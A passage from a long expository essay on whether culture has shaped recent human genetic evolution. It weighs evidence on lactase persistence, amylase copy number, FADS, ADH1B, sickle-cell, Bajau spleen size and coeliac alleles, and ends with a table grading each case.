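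If the same selection acts instead on a single new mutation that adds 0.6 standard deviations per copy, the mutation's advantage is 2%, twenty times larger. In a population of 10,000 it starts at a frequency of one in 20,000. If it survives, it needs about 500 generations, or 13,000 years, to reach 50%, and the average will then have risen by the same 0.6 standard deviations.

This kind of response is fast, but it can only use existing variation, so it can't produce an ability for which nobody carries an allele. It also slows once the trait nears its new best value. Akbari and colleagues, drawing on earlier theory, put the fast phase at about 100 generations, or 2,700 years. The genetic changes that could best keep pace with culture are also the hardest to find good evidence for. Buffalo and Coop (2019), in *The Linked Selection Signature of Rapid Adaptation in Temporal Genomic Data*, point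 out that small frequency changes scattered across the genome can look like random drift.

### Whether human evolution has sped up

If culture keeps creating new conditions, it might speed up genetic evolution as well as change faster than genes can respond. Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, claimed that culture had sped up genetic evolution. They used a catalogue of 3.9 million variable DNA sites in living people of European, African and East Asian ancestry. When a new variant spreads quickly, the stretch of DNA around it spreads too, because the reshuffling of chromosomes between generations has had little time to break it up. A long stretch that many people share therefore suggests recent selection, and its length helps to date that selection.

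The team found so many young variants that they tested whether selection could always have worked at that rate, and they calculated that it could not. A constant rate high enough to explain the recent variants would have left people with at most a tenth of the genetic variation they have, because each spreading variant wipes out variation near it in the genome. It would also have produced an implausible number of adaptive differences between humans and chimpanzees, and nearly 100 times as many high-frequency stretches as the team observed. They concluded that selection had accelerated greatly in the last 40,000 years. In the university's announcement (Mattmiller 2007), Hawks put the rate over the past 5,000 years at roughly 100 times that of any other period.

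They proposed that culture had contributed in two ways, by changing people's environments and by increasing their numbers. Hawks compares a population a hundred times larger to buying a hundred times as many lottery tickets, since it produces a hundred times as many useful mutations in each generation. But growth does not make each mutation spread faster. A mutation that begins as one copy among a hundred times as many people starts at a hundredth of the frequency, and at a 2% advantage it needs about 230 more generations to reach 50%. If the acceleration is real, then, selection is changing more alleles at once, but the lag between a new custom and the genetic response to it is no shorter.

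Other researchers found less selection or interpreted the pattern differently. *Localizing Recent Adaptive Evolution in the Human Genome* (Williamson, Hubisz and colleagues, 2007) used a method that allowed for past changes in population size and identified 101 regions with very strong evidence of a recent sweep, the rapid spread of a favoured variant. Its threshold was strict, so the lower count does not refute the other 2007 claim, but it shows how much the answer depends on the method. Later work raised a larger difficulty. If selection had been so common for tens of thousands of years, many favoured alleles should by now have reached everyone in one region while remaining absent in others, but geneticists have found only a handful. By the formula, an allele that appeared 40,000 years ago in a population of 10,000 and kept a 1% advantage would now be at about 99%.

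Hawks regards the scarcity of completed sweeps as support for his view, because it implies that most of the selection is recent. Akbari and colleagues offer two explanations. Selection pressures may have changed over time, so that few alleles were favoured for long enough to take over, or changes in how people lived over the past ten thousand years may have brought more selection. Only the second explanation requires selection to have accelerated. In support of it, they report that selection on immune and inflammatory traits intensified between the period before farming and the Bronze Age. This evidence is useful but limited, because their oldest samples are 18,000 years old and most are much younger, so few date from before farming.

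In April 2026 Hawks wrote that ancient DNA had confirmed his team's model. He conceded that the team had known too little about population history, which may have inflated its 2007 estimate, and had missed selection on older variants, which lowered it. He had not been sure the estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth. He recalls it as one gene in seven and compares it with the 3,800 or more signals that Akbari and colleagues project, which he equates to about one-sixth of protein-coding genes. Lab Online's *The evolutionary fast lane* (2007) gave the original count as about 1,800 genes, or 7%, which is closer to one in fourteen.

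The agreement is weaker than it looks, whichever figure is used. The 2007 method could detect only new variants, and Akbari and colleagues classify at most a third of their signals as new. Their 3,800 is half the number of entries on a longer list, about half of which they expect to be false. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five regions and found 31 signals that met the usual standard of significance, against 479 in the larger West Eurasian study. Much of that gap may come from sample size, since Hawks notes that the West Eurasian team found only 40 variants when they applied their method to 1,800 genomes from East Asia. His 2007 team reported that strong selection began somewhat earlier in Africa than elsewhere, but that claim will be the hardest to check because ancient DNA survives poorly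 in warm climates.

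## Dairying and the ability to digest milk

Scans for recent selection give different results for many genes, but those that use European samples nearly always find it in one stretch of chromosome 2. That stretch, which contains *LCT*, the gene for lactase, gave the strongest signal in *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, a 2024 study of ancient genomes. Lactase is an enzyme in the small intestine that splits lactose, the main sugar in milk, into glucose and galactose, which the body can absorb.

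Young mammals need the enzyme lactase to digest the lactose in their mothers' milk. After weaning they normally make much less of it, which does them no harm in the wild because wild adults never drink milk. Most humans follow the same pattern. When an adult without lactase drinks fresh milk, bacteria in the colon ferment the lactose, which can cause cramps and diarrhoea, though most people tolerate a small amount. According to *Unlocking Ethiopia’s genomic landscape and its global significance*, a review from January 2026, nearly 35% of the world's people still make lactase as adults, a trait geneticists call lactase persistence.

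### Several mutations with the same effect

The mutations responsible lie about 14,000 DNA letters before *LCT*, in a stretch that helps switch the gene on. In the European variant, written −13910\*T, a T replaces a C 13,910 letters before the gene. One copy is enough to keep lactase active, so the trait is dominant.

*World-wide distributions of lactase persistence alleles and the complex effects of recombination* lists four more variants, found at varying frequencies in Africa and the Middle East. One is typical of Arabia, and another of Kenya and Tanzania. All five sit within about 100 DNA letters of one another. Several of them spread in Ethiopia, which *Diversity of lactase persistence alleles in Ethiopia* (2013) identifies as a soft sweep, meaning that selection made several versions of a useful change more common at once.

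Chance can make one allele common in one population, especially one founded by a few migrants, but it is very unlikely to have done this with five mutations that have the same effect, all among peoples with a history of milking. The trait is also almost absent where people traditionally kept no animals they could milk, as in the Americas and Oceania. This pattern is the best evidence that milk caused the selection.

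India differs because its variant is the European one, as the geneticist who blogs as mathii (2015) points out. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a November 2025 study of South Asian genomes, found that the allele's frequency in each group follows the group's share of ancestry from Eurasian steppe herders almost perfectly (r² = 0.999). Steppe migrants evidently brought the allele, and for most groups ancestry alone explains how common it is. The exceptions were some herding communities, where the study found evidence of selection.

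### Milking came first

In principle, the gene could have come before dairying, if people who could already digest milk took up dairying. Archaeologists can check the order because unglazed pots absorb fat, and the carbon isotope ratios in milk fat differ slightly from those in meat fat. Evershed, Davey Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, compiled about 7,000 fat residues from more than 550 sites, covering the past 9,000 years. People used milk widely from the beginning of farming in Europe, but much more in some places and periods than in others. For example, *4000 years of human dietary evolution in central Germany* reports signs of dairy processing in only one vessel, a strainer, out of 87 from early farmers in Saxony and Bavaria.

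*Hunting for the LCT-13910*T Allele* dates the earliest milk processing in south-eastern Europe to between 8,000 and 9,000 years ago. The LCT-13910*T allele came much later. In *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?*, Segurel, Guarino-Vignon and colleagues (2020) looked for it in 1,434 ancient Eurasians and found the earliest reliable carrier in Ukraine, 5,960 years ago. The table gives the allele's frequency after that.

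| Years ago | Europe | Central Asia |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000–4,000 | 1.2% (3 of 259) | 0% (0 of 64) |
| 4,000–3,000 | 4.6% in the two regions together (13 of 280) | |
| 3,000 to the present | 30.8% (61 of 198) | 5.6% (4 of 72) |

If milking began 9,000 years ago, it preceded the first known carrier by about 3,000 years (110 generations) and the steep rise in Europe by about 6,000 years (220 generations).

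Some delay is expected because a mutation must arise before selection can act on it, and a new mutation stays rare for a long time. In a population of 10,000, an allele that starts as a single copy and gives its carriers a 5% advantage takes about 3,000 years to reach a frequency of 1.2%. The delay is therefore weak evidence that milk was unimportant to early farmers.

Where the allele arose is less certain. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* treats it as absent from Europe until steppe herders arrived around 5,000 years ago. Segurel and colleagues found no copies among 48 people from the herders' Yamnaya-associated cultures, but the allele was so rare everywhere at the time that this is weak evidence that the herders lacked it. The Ukrainian carrier in their study had both steppe and Anatolian farmer ancestry.

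Burger, Link and colleagues (2020), in *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe*, tested whether the steppe migration caused the rise in lactase persistence. They analysed 14 men who appear to have died in battle about 3,200 years ago in the Tollense valley in northern Germany, 18 people from a Bronze Age cemetery at Mokrin in Serbia, and 37 earlier people from eastern Europe and the steppe. Persistence was rare in all three groups, and only about one in eight of the Tollense dead had it. Steppe migrants may have carried the allele west, but it was still uncommon in northern Germany some 1,800 years after they began to arrive, so migration alone does not explain how common it later became.

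### How strong the selection was, and when

Estimates of the allele's advantage run from under 2% to 19%. Bersaglieri, Sabeti and colleagues (2004), who had DNA only from living people, put it between 9% and 19% in *Genetic Signatures of Strong Recent Positive Selection at the Lactase Gene*. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation*, which used Finnish genomes, estimated 2.5%, with a range of 0.3% to 19%. It dated the mutation to 11,200 years ago, with a range of 1,500 to 64,900, but both ranges are too wide to rule out much.

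Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, simulated the spread of farming, dairying and the allele together across Europe and western Asia. In the model, the allele helped only people in dairying groups. The team ran the simulation many times with different dates, places and strengths of selection, and kept the runs that best matched the real arrival dates of farming and the allele's frequencies today. In those runs, selection began about 7,500 years ago among dairy farmers between the central Balkans and central Europe, and the allele gave a selective advantage of nearly 10%.

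Ancient DNA fits this result poorly. In a single population of 10,000, an allele with that starting point and advantage would have passed 30% by 4,500 years ago, when its actual frequency was about 1%. The simulation's mismatch is smaller, because an allele takes longer to cross a continent than to spread through one population. But Itan and colleagues fitted the simulation to present-day frequencies, which can't distinguish an early, slow rise from a late, fast one.

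Studies that include ancient DNA mostly give lower values, though Burger and colleagues estimated 6%. The 2024 scan estimated 1.9%, and *An approximate full-likelihood method for inferring selection and allele frequency trajectories* reports 1.6% from living people's genomes and 1.8% from an earlier analysis of ancient genomes.

Some of this disagreement may come from how a model treats dominance. Since one copy of the allele does the whole job, a second adds nothing, and selection weakens as carriers become common. The change per generation is then roughly

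Δ*p* ≈ *s* · *p*(1 − *p*)²,

with an extra factor of 1 − *p* compared with the formula for the poisonous root. Suppose the allele stood at 4.6% about 3,500 years ago and has since risen to 72%, its frequency in Britain today. The root formula needs an advantage of about 3% per generation for this, and the dominant one about 5%. Both calculations ignore migration, which could have done part of the work.

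The studies also differ on when selection was strongest. Colbran and colleagues let its strength vary over time and found strong selection at *LCT* until about 100 generations (2,700 years) ago, then a decline towards the present. In the 2024 scan, the allele rises in frequency from about 6,000 years ago until today. *Leveraging ancient DNA* finds a signal only in the historical period, but its method relies on many people sharing a few long stretches of DNA, which is noticeable only once the allele is fairly common. Its result is therefore better evidence of when the allele became frequent than of when selection started.

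The German evidence suggests that the decline in selection was gradual or came later in the north. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* (Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues, 2014) reports persistence in 72% of a medieval German sample, which implies an allele frequency of about 47%. At Tollense it had been about 7%. If selection at 5% had stopped 2,700 years ago, it would have raised the frequency only to about 15%. Either selection continued well after that or people who carried the allele more often moved in. Both German samples are small and may not represent the whole region.

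*LCT* also passes the significance threshold of Akbari and colleagues. However, their main test assumes constant selection, so for an allele whose advantage rose and fell, the estimate is closer to an average over the whole period.

### Why digesting milk helped

An advantage of several per cent per generation is very large, and nobody has shown what caused it. *The lactase persistence allele* (mathii, 2019) describes the reason for the selection as still "somewhat unclear".

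The oldest explanation is that digesting lactose provides extra energy, up to 190 kilocalories from the roughly 47 g in a litre of cow's milk. But people without lactase still get milk's fat and protein, which provide most of its energy, and cheese and yogurt let them consume much more of both. Europeans were making cheese by about 7,000 years ago, before the earliest known carrier of the allele lived.

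Another proposal is that the calcium in milk might have protected northerners' bones. Skin makes little vitamin D in a northern winter, and without it the body absorbs calcium poorly. This would explain why persistence is so common around the North Sea and the Baltic, but not why it is found in Arabia and East Africa, where there is plenty of sun. Itan and colleagues also found that their simulation could reproduce the European pattern without stronger selection in the north. Fermented milk supplies calcium too, so people without persistence could have got calcium that way.

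Milk is also a source of water, and for a desert herder it may be the safest drink available. But a person without lactase would lose more fluid through diarrhoea than the milk provides. This explanation for lactase persistence fits camel herders in Arabia much better than farmers in Denmark.

Evershed and colleagues tested whether milk use itself drove the selection. If it did, the allele should have spread fastest where and when people used the most milk. But models in which the strength of selection followed the amount of milk fat in the pots fit the ancient DNA no better than a model with uniform selection since the beginning of farming. The team also analysed data on 500,000 living people in the UK Biobank, a health database. Those with the persistence genotype drank only slightly more milk, and had no consistent advantage in health or in measures related to fitness.

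Evershed and colleagues propose instead that milk was harmless to most people without lactase in ordinary times, but dangerous in bad ones. A well-fed adult recovers from diarrhoea, but a starving one may not. In a famine, people might also have finished their cheese and had only fresh milk left. Milk could also have been dangerous to people with gut infections, since the diarrhoea it caused would add to their fluid loss. To test this, they used swings in population size, the density of settlement and the use of wild animals as rough stand-ins for hunger and exposure to disease. Models based on these explained the allele's history better than models based on milk use.

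This is the best-supported explanation for Europe so far, but the support is indirect. Settlement density changed along with diet, trade, herd size and much else, so a good fit doesn't show that disease was the cause. Segurel and colleagues see a difficulty with the famine version, because cattle starve too, and a starving cow gives no milk. The British data can't test the famine version because they come from people who have rarely been hungry.

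Children may matter more than these accounts suggest. Segurel and colleagues point out that persistent and non-persistent children differ in lactase from as early as age three, and that symptoms may be worse in small bodies. Early Iron Age people in Germany fed animal milk to infants and toddlers from ceramic bottles. Dying at four prevents a person from having any children, whereas illness at forty prevents few births, so even a small effect on child mortality could produce strong selection, though nobody seems to have tested this.

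Some of the selection that geneticists attribute to milk may also have had nothing to do with lactase. The 2024 scan examined 5,608 variable sites in the region around *LCT* and found that most of the variants at strongly selected sites began to spread before −13910\*T did, so selection may first have favored another trait influenced by nearby DNA.

There is also little evidence for the last step of the coevolution loop, in which the genetic change alters the custom. Itan and colleagues assumed that dairying is more beneficial in populations that can digest milk. Hawks describes new technologies and social arrangements as outcomes of dairying, alongside the spread of the allele, but he does not say that the allele caused them. People had milked animals and made cheese for thousands of years without the allele, and in British genotype data it has only a weak effect on how much milk people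 drink. The effect could have been stronger in the past, since modern Britons can buy milk whatever their genes.

### Herders who never adapted

Central Asia is a difficult case for the idea that milk alone drives selection. Mongols get about 35% of their dietary energy from dairy products in summer, and people in northern Kazakhstan were drinking mare's milk 5,500 years ago. Yet when Segurel and colleagues compiled genotypes for 963 people from 30 Central Asian populations, they estimated that only 12.2% of herders were lactase persistent, compared with 17.5% of farmers, who rely less on animals.

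The allele was present in Kazakhstan 3,713 years ago, so it had time to spread, but it has stayed at around 5% in the region since the Iron Age. Segurel and colleagues calculate that a 4% advantage over the past 3,000 years would have taken it from 5% to 51%, making 76% of people lactase persistent. They conclude that selection there was weak. Repeated migration could also have kept the allele rare, even if it was useful. For example, East Asian hunter-gatherers, who probably lacked it, took up horse herding about 3,500 years ago and later expanded westwards.

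Segurel and colleagues prefer the explanation that Central Asians process milk in ways that make it easier to digest. They report that herders in the region never drink it raw, but heat it and add a little to tea, or turn it into yogurt, curd, butter or kumis, a mildly alcoholic drink made from mare's milk. Mare's milk has more lactose than cow's milk, 6.6 g per 100 g against 4.7 g, but it ferments readily, and fermentation cuts the lactose to between 0.2 and 4 g. The bacteria in kumis also survive in the gut and keep breaking down lactose there. In trials, people who had trouble digesting milk had 60% to 80% fewer symptoms from yogurt and kefir than from the same amount of lactose in unfermented milk.

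This is escape by shielding, because fermentation breaks down much of the lactose before people consume it, so carriers of the allele gain little over everyone else. It is also a plausible real case of the cultural pre-emption in Laland's model, where a custom solves a problem before genes can. If the formula for the poisonous root is applied here, *c*, the share of people who follow the relevant custom, should count only those who drink fresh milk. In Central Asia that share is close to zero, however many animals people milk.

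But Europeans also knew how to make cheese, and the allele spread among them anyway. Knowing how to make it can't be enough, so the difference must lie in how consistently people did it. Segurel and colleagues suggest that cattle matter, since northern Europeans and the lactase-persistent peoples of Africa traditionally herded them, while southern Europeans kept mostly sheep and goats. Cows may have given more milk than people could process, so they drank some of it fresh. Climate, mobility and taste are other possible explanations. Little is known about how traditional herders elsewhere prepare their milk. Tibetans would be a good test, since they have long eaten mostly fermented yak products, but the only study of their lactase persistence so far covered 30 people and found a rate of 30%.

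People might adapt to milk within their lifetimes, without genetic change or fermented food, if drinking it regularly increases the gut bacteria that break down lactose without causing symptoms. Segurel and colleagues consider this possible but unproven, and propose testing people's lactase and gut bacteria together.

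## Starch, alcohol, malaria and other cases of diet and disease

Most other proposed cases of culture changing human genes have less support than the one for milk. A good case needs dates for both the practice and the genetic change, and evidence other than timing that the practice caused the change. Evidence of cause matters most, because nearly every allele that spread in the past 10,000 years did so after farming had begun somewhere.

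### Starch

Starch consists of long chains of sugar molecules, which the enzyme amylase cuts into pieces that the body can absorb. In humans, the amylase gene *AMY1* is active in the salivary glands, and *AMY2A* and *AMY2B* are active in the pancreas. Chimpanzees have two copies of *AMY1*, one on each chromosome of the pair, while people have between 2 and 20.

Perry and colleagues (2007), in *Diet and the evolution of human amylase gene copy number variation*, showed that people with more copies of the amylase gene have more amylase in their saliva. They then compared three populations that ate a lot of starch (Japanese, European Americans and the Hadza foragers of Tanzania) with four that ate little (two groups of rainforest foragers, the Datog herders of Tanzania and the Yakut of Siberia). The starch eaters had more copies on average. Shared ancestry was an unlikely explanation, because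 the Hadza were closer in copy number to the distant Japanese than to the neighbouring Datog.

The comparison involved only living people, so it could not date the change or show its direction. Starch eaters might have gained copies after farming began, or everyone might once have had many copies and peoples who ate little starch lost some. *Selective sweep on human amylase genes postdates the split with Neanderthals* found evidence of both in 480 genomes, but the gains came long before farming, in an early sweep that replaced the single copy of *AMY1* with multiple copies. Later, some populations lost copies, most of all in north-east Siberia, where 52% of chromosomes lack *AMY2A* and tend to have few copies of *AMY1*.

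Nobody had found a clear sign of selection on *AMY1* copy number after farming began, but scans for long stretches of shared DNA work well only when the favoured variant arose just once. Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues (2024) report in *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus* that the number of *AMY1* copies changes about once in every 4,800 times a parent passes on the chromosome. The same copy number has therefore arisen many times on chromosomes with different surrounding DNA, so selection for it leaves little trace in that DNA.

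In 2024, two teams sequenced the whole amylase region in long pieces and then counted gene copies directly in ancient genomes. This let them date the first duplications separately from the rise in copy number. One team was Bolognini and colleagues, and the other was Yilmaz, Karageorgiou and colleagues, who published *Reconstruction of the human amylase locus reveals ancient duplications seeding modern-day variation*.

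Both teams date the first duplications to long before farming. Bolognini and colleagues trace every version of the region in living people to a three-copy ancestor about 279,000 years ago, and found only single-copy chromosomes in three Neanderthals and a Denisovan (a member of another extinct human group). Yilmaz and colleagues found extra copies in four of eight Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes, including about five in a Neanderthal from Goyet in Belgium. They think the duplications probably began before our ancestors split from these groups, about 800,000 years ago. Many of the eight genomes are of low quality, and Yilmaz and colleagues accept that technical error or interbreeding could explain the result. Whichever date is right, farming can't have produced the extra copies, because a man who lived in Siberia 45,000 years ago had six and a person from Romania 34,000 years ago had eight.

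More recently, Bolognini and colleagues studied 533 ancient genomes from Europe and western Asia and found that the average number of *AMY1* copies per person rose by about 2.9 over the past 12,000 years. They could reconstruct the region confidently in 288 of these people. The share of chromosomes with duplications rose from about 12% to 86%, and three statistical methods estimated the average selective advantage at 1.75% to 2.7%. The odds formula gives only about 0.85% per generation for the same rise, as expected if the study's *s* measures the advantage of inheriting the favoured version from both parents.

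Migration could have produced part of this increase. Farmers from Anatolia largely replaced Europe's hunter-gatherers, and if they arrived with more copies, the European average would have risen without selection. Only one of the three methods accounted for this migration. It still found selection, starting about 9,000 years ago, and no simulation without selection matched the observed rise.

Estimates of when selection acted are less consistent. When Bolognini and colleagues allowed the strength of selection to vary over time, they found that it peaked between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago, before farming reached Europe, and has since fallen to almost nothing. Yilmaz and colleagues, using 68 ancient genomes, place the increase in copy number in the last 4,000 years. They found no significant difference in copy number between European farmers and hunter-gatherers during the 5,000 years when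 the two lived side by side. They consider an adaptation to starch plausible but not established, partly because nobody knows how extra copies help. Perry and colleagues suggested that extra copies improve digestion and may protect people weakened by intestinal disease. A link with body weight failed to replicate, and extra copies seem to increase tooth decay.

Evidence from outside Europe strengthens the case. Bolognini and colleagues compared 33 populations and found more *AMY1* copies in those that traditionally farmed than in those that fished, hunted or herded. Andean potato growers are a good independent test because they took up farming separately and with a different crop. Scheer, Landau and colleagues studied them in *Rapid adaptive increase of amylase gene copy number in Indigenous Andeans*, as part of a sample of 3,723 people from 85 populations, according to Nature Asia. About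 60% of the Peruvian Andeans had ten or more copies, and the increase coincides with the estimated start of potato domestication about 10,000 years ago. Live Science's *Thanks to natural selection, Indigenous Andeans may digest potatoes better than anyone* reports an advantage of 1.24% for people with more copies. An advantage of that size would take an allele from 1% to about 50% over 10,000 years. The Andeans' ancestors probably already had both high and low copy numbers, according to the University at Buffalo (2026), so selection had variation to work on from the start.

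*AMY1* is specific to apes, but other mammals have also gained amylase genes. *Independent amylase gene copy number bursts correlate with dietary preferences in mammals* examined 46 species and found that dogs, pigs, boars, mice and rats had each done so independently. Several of these animals eat human leftovers or stored grain.

But people ate starch long before they farmed. Janiak (2019), in *Of starch and spit*, mentions starch residues in hearths from 120,000 years ago. *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation* reports about nine copies of *AMY1* in one ancient person from Japan and about ten in another, and concludes that high copy numbers existed there before rice farming spread. Yilmaz and colleagues even suggest, though nobody has tested it, that extra copies made people more willing to eat wild grains and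 so helped bring about farming. In that case, genetic change would have helped start the custom before farming began to act on the genes.

### Fats

The body needs long-chain fatty acids for its cell membranes, especially in the brain. Meat and fish supply them directly, whereas plants mostly supply shorter ones that the body must lengthen. The genes *FADS1* and *FADS2* encode enzymes for this conversion and have an ancestral version and a more efficient derived one. If farmers ate more grain and less meat and fish, the derived version should have helped them.

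The variant's frequency in Europe rose from under 10% about 10,000 years ago to 60–75% today, according to *The role of Beringia in human adaptation to Arctic conditions*. If selection alone caused the rise, the variant's advantage must have been at least 0.7% per generation. *Interpreting Clinical Trials With Omega-3 Supplements in the Context of Ancestry* attributes the change to farming diets. It also describes selection in South Asia for a *FADS2* variant that lengthens fatty acids more efficiently, possibly an adaptation to a more vegetarian diet.

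The derived version is about 688,000 years old according to *Evolution of Hominin Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Metabolism*. *Adaptive Evolution of the FADS Gene Cluster within Africa* argues that it swept through African populations before people left the continent, which the paper puts at about 85,000 years ago. Hunting large animals, and later fishing with hooks, would have given people a steadier supply of long-chain fats and so removed much of the derived version's advantage. Culture would then have shielded people from selection until farming partly undid the effect. This explanation fits the evidence reasonably well, but the diets of 85,000 years ago are mostly guesswork.

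The *FADS* genes also show that a scan can lead researchers to attribute selection to the wrong population. Several studies had reported selection at these genes in Native Americans and explained it as adaptation to Arctic food during the crossing from Asia. Their test compares three populations and estimates how much of the difference between them arose in one. Mathieson (2020), in *Limited Evidence for Selection at the FADS Locus in Native American Populations*, showed that Europeans, and possibly East Asians, had changed after the populations separated. Native Americans stood out because they had kept the older version, which was already common in northern Eurasia when their ancestors left.

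The link to plant-based diets is plausible but incomplete. The *FADS* genes also affect blood lipids and blood cells, so selection could have favoured the derived version for another reason.

### Alcohol

The liver breaks alcohol down into acetaldehyde, a toxic substance that causes flushing and nausea, and then breaks down the acetaldehyde. A variant of the gene *ADH1B* speeds up the first reaction. People who carry it have a lower risk of alcoholism, probably because drinking makes them feel unwell. (Papers call the variant 47His or 48His depending on how they number the protein.)

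Peng, Shi and colleagues (2010), in *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations*, proposed that rice farming had favoured the Arg47His variant. They tested 2,275 people from 38 populations across China and found that the variant becomes rarer from east to west. They argued that rice growers could make alcoholic drinks in quantity, so a variant that discouraged heavy drinking became useful. In support of this proposal, *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* found the variant at 71% in a Chinese sample, too common for chance to explain easily, and noted that estimates of the variant's age match the beginning of rice farming.

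The geographic pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because farming populations took both their rice and their genes with them as they grew and moved. A variant that happened to be common among early rice growers would be common today wherever they settled, even if it had never helped anyone. Selection probably occurred, but *Ethnic Related Selection for an ADH Class I Variant within East Asia* found that it differed between ethnic groups, so rice may not be the whole explanation.

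The variant also became more common where nobody depended on rice. *Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations* reports separate selection for it in south-west Asia, in samples that included Ashkenazi and Ethiopian Jews and Palestinians. Akbari and colleagues estimate its *s* at 2.3% in western Eurasia. A broader hypothesis about farming and alcohol could still be true, since wheat and barley also make beer. But according to the south-west Asian study, protection from alcoholism is an unlikely reason for the selection. Heavy drinking does much of its damage in middle age, after most people have had their children. Nobody knows what else the variant did for its carriers, and its age in south-west Asia is uncertain.

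### Malaria

A child who inherits two copies of the sickle-cell allele develops sickle-cell disease, which killed most of its victims in childhood before modern treatment. A child with one copy is usually healthy and resists severe malaria. In 1958 the anthropologist Frank Livingstone argued, in *Anthropological Implications of Sickle Cell Gene Distribution in West Africa*, that farming had made this resistance valuable. His argument is the basis of the yam growers' example. Undisturbed rainforest has few of the sunlit pools in which the region's main malaria mosquito breeds, because its floor is shaded and its soil absorbs the rain. Farmers' settled villages also gave the mosquitoes plenty of people to bite. Livingstone argued that the allele was still rare among some peoples in malarial areas because they had taken up farming late or had only recently acquired the allele. He could not date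 the allele, so he relied on the distribution of languages and crops.

Geneticists later thought for a time that the sickle-cell mutation had arisen independently in several places. *Evolutionary history of sickle-cell mutation* describes the older view that these mutations coincided with the adoption of farming 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. It favours a single origin, partly because mutations in the gene are too rare for the same change to have occurred so often. *Genetic comparison of sickle cell anaemia cohorts* cites two estimates of the mutation's age, about 7,300 and about 22,000 years. Both are too early for West African farming to have created the conditions for the mutation.

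Livingstone's argument concerned the spread of the allele, and an old mutation could have stayed rare until farming made it useful. Suppose non-carriers leave a fraction *a* fewer children than carriers because of malaria, and people with two copies leave a fraction *b* fewer because of sickle-cell disease. The allele then settles at a frequency of

*q* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *b* is 1, meaning that nobody with the disease has children, and the allele settles at 10%, then *a* is about 0.11. Under selection this strong, an allele that starts at 0.1% reaches 9% in about 58 generations, or 1,550 years. Before malaria became common, the allele would have done the population very little harm, since at 0.1% only one person in a million has two copies. A mutation that is 22,000 years old could therefore have started to become common 5,000 years ago.

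Dating the allele's rise would require ancient genomes from West and Central Africa, which are scarce. Its later spread is somewhat clearer. According to *Multi-centric origins and gene flow shape the diversity of β-thalassemia mutations*, the allele travelled with the Bantu expansion, in which farmers from around present-day Cameroon settled much of the continent. This complicates Livingstone's evidence, just as the spread of rice growers complicates the case for *ADH1B*, because the allele and farming would overlap on the map even if clearing the forest had not increased malaria. For this allele, though, medical evidence shows that carriers resist malaria, so the uncertainty is only about how much farming increased the disease.

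Sickle-cell is also one of the few cases where someone has proposed how the genetic change affected the custom. In 1967 Stephen Wiesenfeld suggested that, as the allele spread and fewer people fell ill, villages could put more labour into farming, which increased malaria and favoured the allele further. That would be full coevolution, but there is little evidence for it.

### Diving

The Bajau of South-East Asia have lived from the sea for more than 1,000 years and traditionally dive for fish and shellfish on a single breath. During a dive the spleen contracts and releases stored red blood cells, which carry extra oxygen. In *Physiological and Genetic Adaptations to Diving in Sea Nomads*, Melissa Ilardo and colleagues (2018) used ultrasound to measure the spleens of 59 Bajau and 34 Saluan, a neighbouring people who farm and dive little, and found that the Bajau spleens were about 50% larger.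 Bajau who did not dive had spleens as large as those of Bajau who did, so training in adulthood was not the cause.

The team then searched both groups' genomes and found signs of selection in the Bajau near *PDE10A*, a gene that seems to affect thyroid hormone levels. Bajau with the favoured variant had larger spleens. This is better evidence of mechanism than most such cases have, but the sample is small, and the whole community might share a diet, infection or childhood habit that enlarges the spleen. The researchers did not measure whether people with larger spleens had more children.

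A thousand years is also barely enough time for a 2% advantage to double an allele's odds. The variant must have had a larger advantage or already been fairly common, or the ancestors of the Bajau must have been diving for much longer than their recorded history.

### Wheat and coeliac disease

In people with coeliac disease, gluten (the protein in wheat, barley and rye) causes the immune system to damage the gut. Akbari and colleagues found that the main risk allele, a variant of the immune gene *HLA-DQB1*, rose from about 0% to about 20% in western Eurasia over the last 4,000 years, with an *s* of 4.4%. People with two copies are 19 times as susceptible to the disease. The allele spread faster than almost any other in their study, even though a diet of bread should have selected against it.

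Akbari and colleagues conclude that the infections that favoured the gene did not come only or largely with farming. Crowded villages and farm animals expose people to infections that an immune gene might resist, but farming in south-west Asia was already some 7,500 years old when the gene began to become more common. Whatever the infections were, the benefit to carriers of resisting them must have outweighed the harm from eating bread.

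As with lactase, the delay is not conclusive. Even with this advantage, an allele that began as a single copy among 10,000 people would have needed about 6,500 years to reach 1%. The delay is harder to explain if several people already carried the allele when farming began. Later changes in how people lived could also have been responsible. Akbari and colleagues mention larger populations and closer contact with animals as possible reasons selection on immune genes intensified in the Bronze Age. In that case, culture would still have changed selection on genes, but through a practice other than farming itself, and nobody has identified that practice.

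### The cases graded

A case is graded strong in the table only if both the practice and the genetic change have been dated and there is evidence of causation that does not depend on timing.

| Case | Is the practice dated? | Is the genetic change dated? | Did the practice cause it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk and lactase, Europe | Yes, about 9,000 years ago | Yes, mostly the last 4,000 years | Very likely, though the reason for the advantage is unclear | Strong |
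| Farming and amylase copies, western Eurasia | Yes, from 11,500 years ago | Yes, but studies disagree on when selection was strongest | Probably, with some help from migration | Fairly strong |
| Potatoes and amylase copies, Andes | Yes, about 10,000 years ago | Estimated at about the same time | Probably | Fairly strong |
| Plant-based diets and *FADS*, Europe | Yes, with farming | Yes, the last 10,000 years | Plausible, but the genes have many other effects | Moderate |
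| Forest clearing and the sickle-cell allele | Roughly, 4,000–5,000 years ago | The mutation is, within wide limits, but not its rise | Malaria did, and farming probably increased malaria | Moderate |
| Diving and spleen size, Bajau | Roughly, over 1,000 years ago | No | Plausible, from one small study | Weak to moderate |
| Rice and *ADH1B*, East Asia | Rice farming is, heavy drinking is not | Roughly | Doubtful, since the variant also rose in regions without rice | Weak |
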